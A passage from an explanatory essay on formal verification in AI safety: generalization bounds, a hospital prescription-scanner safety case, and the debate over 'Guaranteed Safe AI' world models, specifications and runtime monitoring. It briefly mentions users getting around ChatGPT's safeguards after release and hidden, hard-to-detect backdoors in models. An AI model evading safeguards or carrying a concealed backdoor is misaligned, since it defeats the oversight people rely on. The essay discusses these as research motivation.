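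where the total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If 10% of prescriptions start coming from a new type of scanner, the error can rise by up to 10 percentage points. A developer usually can't calculate this distance for future data. In Koonce's plant-disease example, a valid bound from laboratory photographs would have been compatible with the 82% error rate in the field.

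A classifier with a low average error rate can also make most of its errors on one kind of input. If 1% of prescriptions are for eight tablets, a classifier with a 1% error rate might misread every one of them. An application may need both MLCert's guarantee, which covers average accuracy, and a robustness theorem, which guarantees that the answer stays the same for every nearby image but not that it is correct.

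*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) later formalized a more refined kind of bound in Lean. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm (2026) uses verification tools to bound a learning algorithm's stability, roughly how little its result changes when its training data change slightly. A new inequality converts this into a bound on the gap between error on the sample and error on the whole distribution. Elmecker-Plakolm reports bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods, including for classifiers trained on top of large language models.

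### A Lean theorem in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Christensen and colleagues cite an earlier safety case, for ACAS Xu with a safety net, that uses a diagram to link each claim to its evidence. A Lean theorem supports one claim in such an argument, and other evidence has to support the assumptions that connect this claim to the application.

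For the hospital, a theorem about the region around one test image is of little use, because every prescription is a new image. The system can instead compute the margin from the first section around each scanned image, and accept the image only if the margin over every other digit exceeds the allowance for rounding. The Lean theorem would then support this claim:

*If the system accepts an image and scanner noise changed each brightness by at most 0.02, the classifier gives the same answer as it would without the noise.*

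The evidence would consist of the theorem, its axiom audit and the refinement proofs for the deployed program. The safety case would also list what the claim assumes and what else the hospital needs:

| Assumption | Owner | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner noise stays within 0.02 per pixel | Scanner engineer | Scan a printed reference card every hour and compare the pixels |
| The running program and weights are the ones in the proof | Software engineer | Compare file hashes at start-up and run images with known scores |
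| The image shows the whole number | Pharmacy manager | Reject the scan if a corner mark is missing or ink touches the edge of the box |
| The classifier would read the noise-free image correctly | Machine-learning team | A pharmacist compares the answer with the prescription |
| The dispenser releases the number it receives | Equipment engineer | Weigh the tablets |

If a check fails, the dispenser stops and a pharmacist takes over. The theorem does not support the fourth assumption. A test-set bound like MLCert's could support it on average, but only while handwriting and scanners stay similar to those in the test set. The hospital might therefore keep having a pharmacist check every prescription until it has enough data to justify checking only a sample.

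The checks can fail too. Scanning the card hourly could miss a fault that begins five minutes after a scan, and the scales could miss one extra tablet if the tablets are very light. The owner of each assumption should estimate how often its check misses a failure, since these estimates are the terms in the earlier bound on accidents.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including many more of these premises in the proof itself, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

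Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, as in the ten Reluplex properties. Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example of the broader approach. It used flight equations as the world model and the 500-foot limit as the specification, and it found collisions that the input-output properties did not rule out.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a backdoor in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on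 the probability of harm instead of certainty, and they want society to decide collectively how much risk to allow.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one of the most detailed replies, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and that any model of the physical world is a rough approximation. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in the onboard computer system, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson would expect companies to have already proved that their drones never crash if they could, because such a proof would be so valuable.

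The dangers that worry AI safety researchers most are even harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. Dickson notes that a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A modeller would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Even if the proof were finished, a buyer would have to inspect a DNA synthesis machine to confirm that it matches the one in the proof.

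Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This formula is useful, but a strong guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. For a controller that acts once a second for three hours, n is 10,800. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 34%. A guarantee of 99.9% would require ε to be below about 9 × 10⁻⁸, and someone would have to justify that bound.

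Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a harmful plan has to work in only one way, while a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant effect. It also doesn't follow that people could read and audit whatever model the AI system uses, and they acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour. Their third argument is stronger. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

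Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to Dickson in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model that guarantees only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more. It also needs less complete data about the initial state. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed.

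ACAS Xu shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this answer. Bak and Tran's model does not overapproximate real air traffic, because its intruder always flies straight. A sound model could allow the intruder to turn in any way. But as they point out, a faster intruder that steers towards the aircraft can clearly cause a collision. The broader model would include such encounters, so nobody could prove the aircraft safe without restricting the intruder again. For DNA synthesis, it would be sound to treat every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, but the machine would block most new research.

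A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. This criticism seems too strong for simple machines in controlled surroundings, since engineers already prove such properties for some controllers. But neither Ammann nor Dalrymple and colleagues give an example that would refute it for human bodies or societies.

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations depart from the world model. The verifier then only has to prove that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover, which may require looking just a few steps ahead. This partly answers Dickson's concern that guarantees will cover only short periods. However, the backup needs its own safety argument, and it can't retrieve a harmful DNA sequence that somebody has already made.

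A guarantee that depends on a world model needs monitoring for the same reason that the hospital's theorem needs the scanner's reference card. The same critic considers monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee, which would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

Verifying software is less disputed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified tools, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Dickson expects verification to reduce bugs in important code, and Ammann lists securing critical infrastructure among the benefits of her approach.

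Whether AI can help with the rest depends on which part of the work is hardest. Language models wrote proofs for Browne and colleagues and for Sadalski and colleagues, which suggests that proving is getting easier. But Dickson is mainly concerned with the modelling and specification that come before proving, and both projects began with an existing program. In 2025, ARIA, the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme on this approach, dropped its plan to fund a new organization for building specialized AI systems. It expected frontier models to reach the same technical goals through general progress, and decided to concentrate on tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs.
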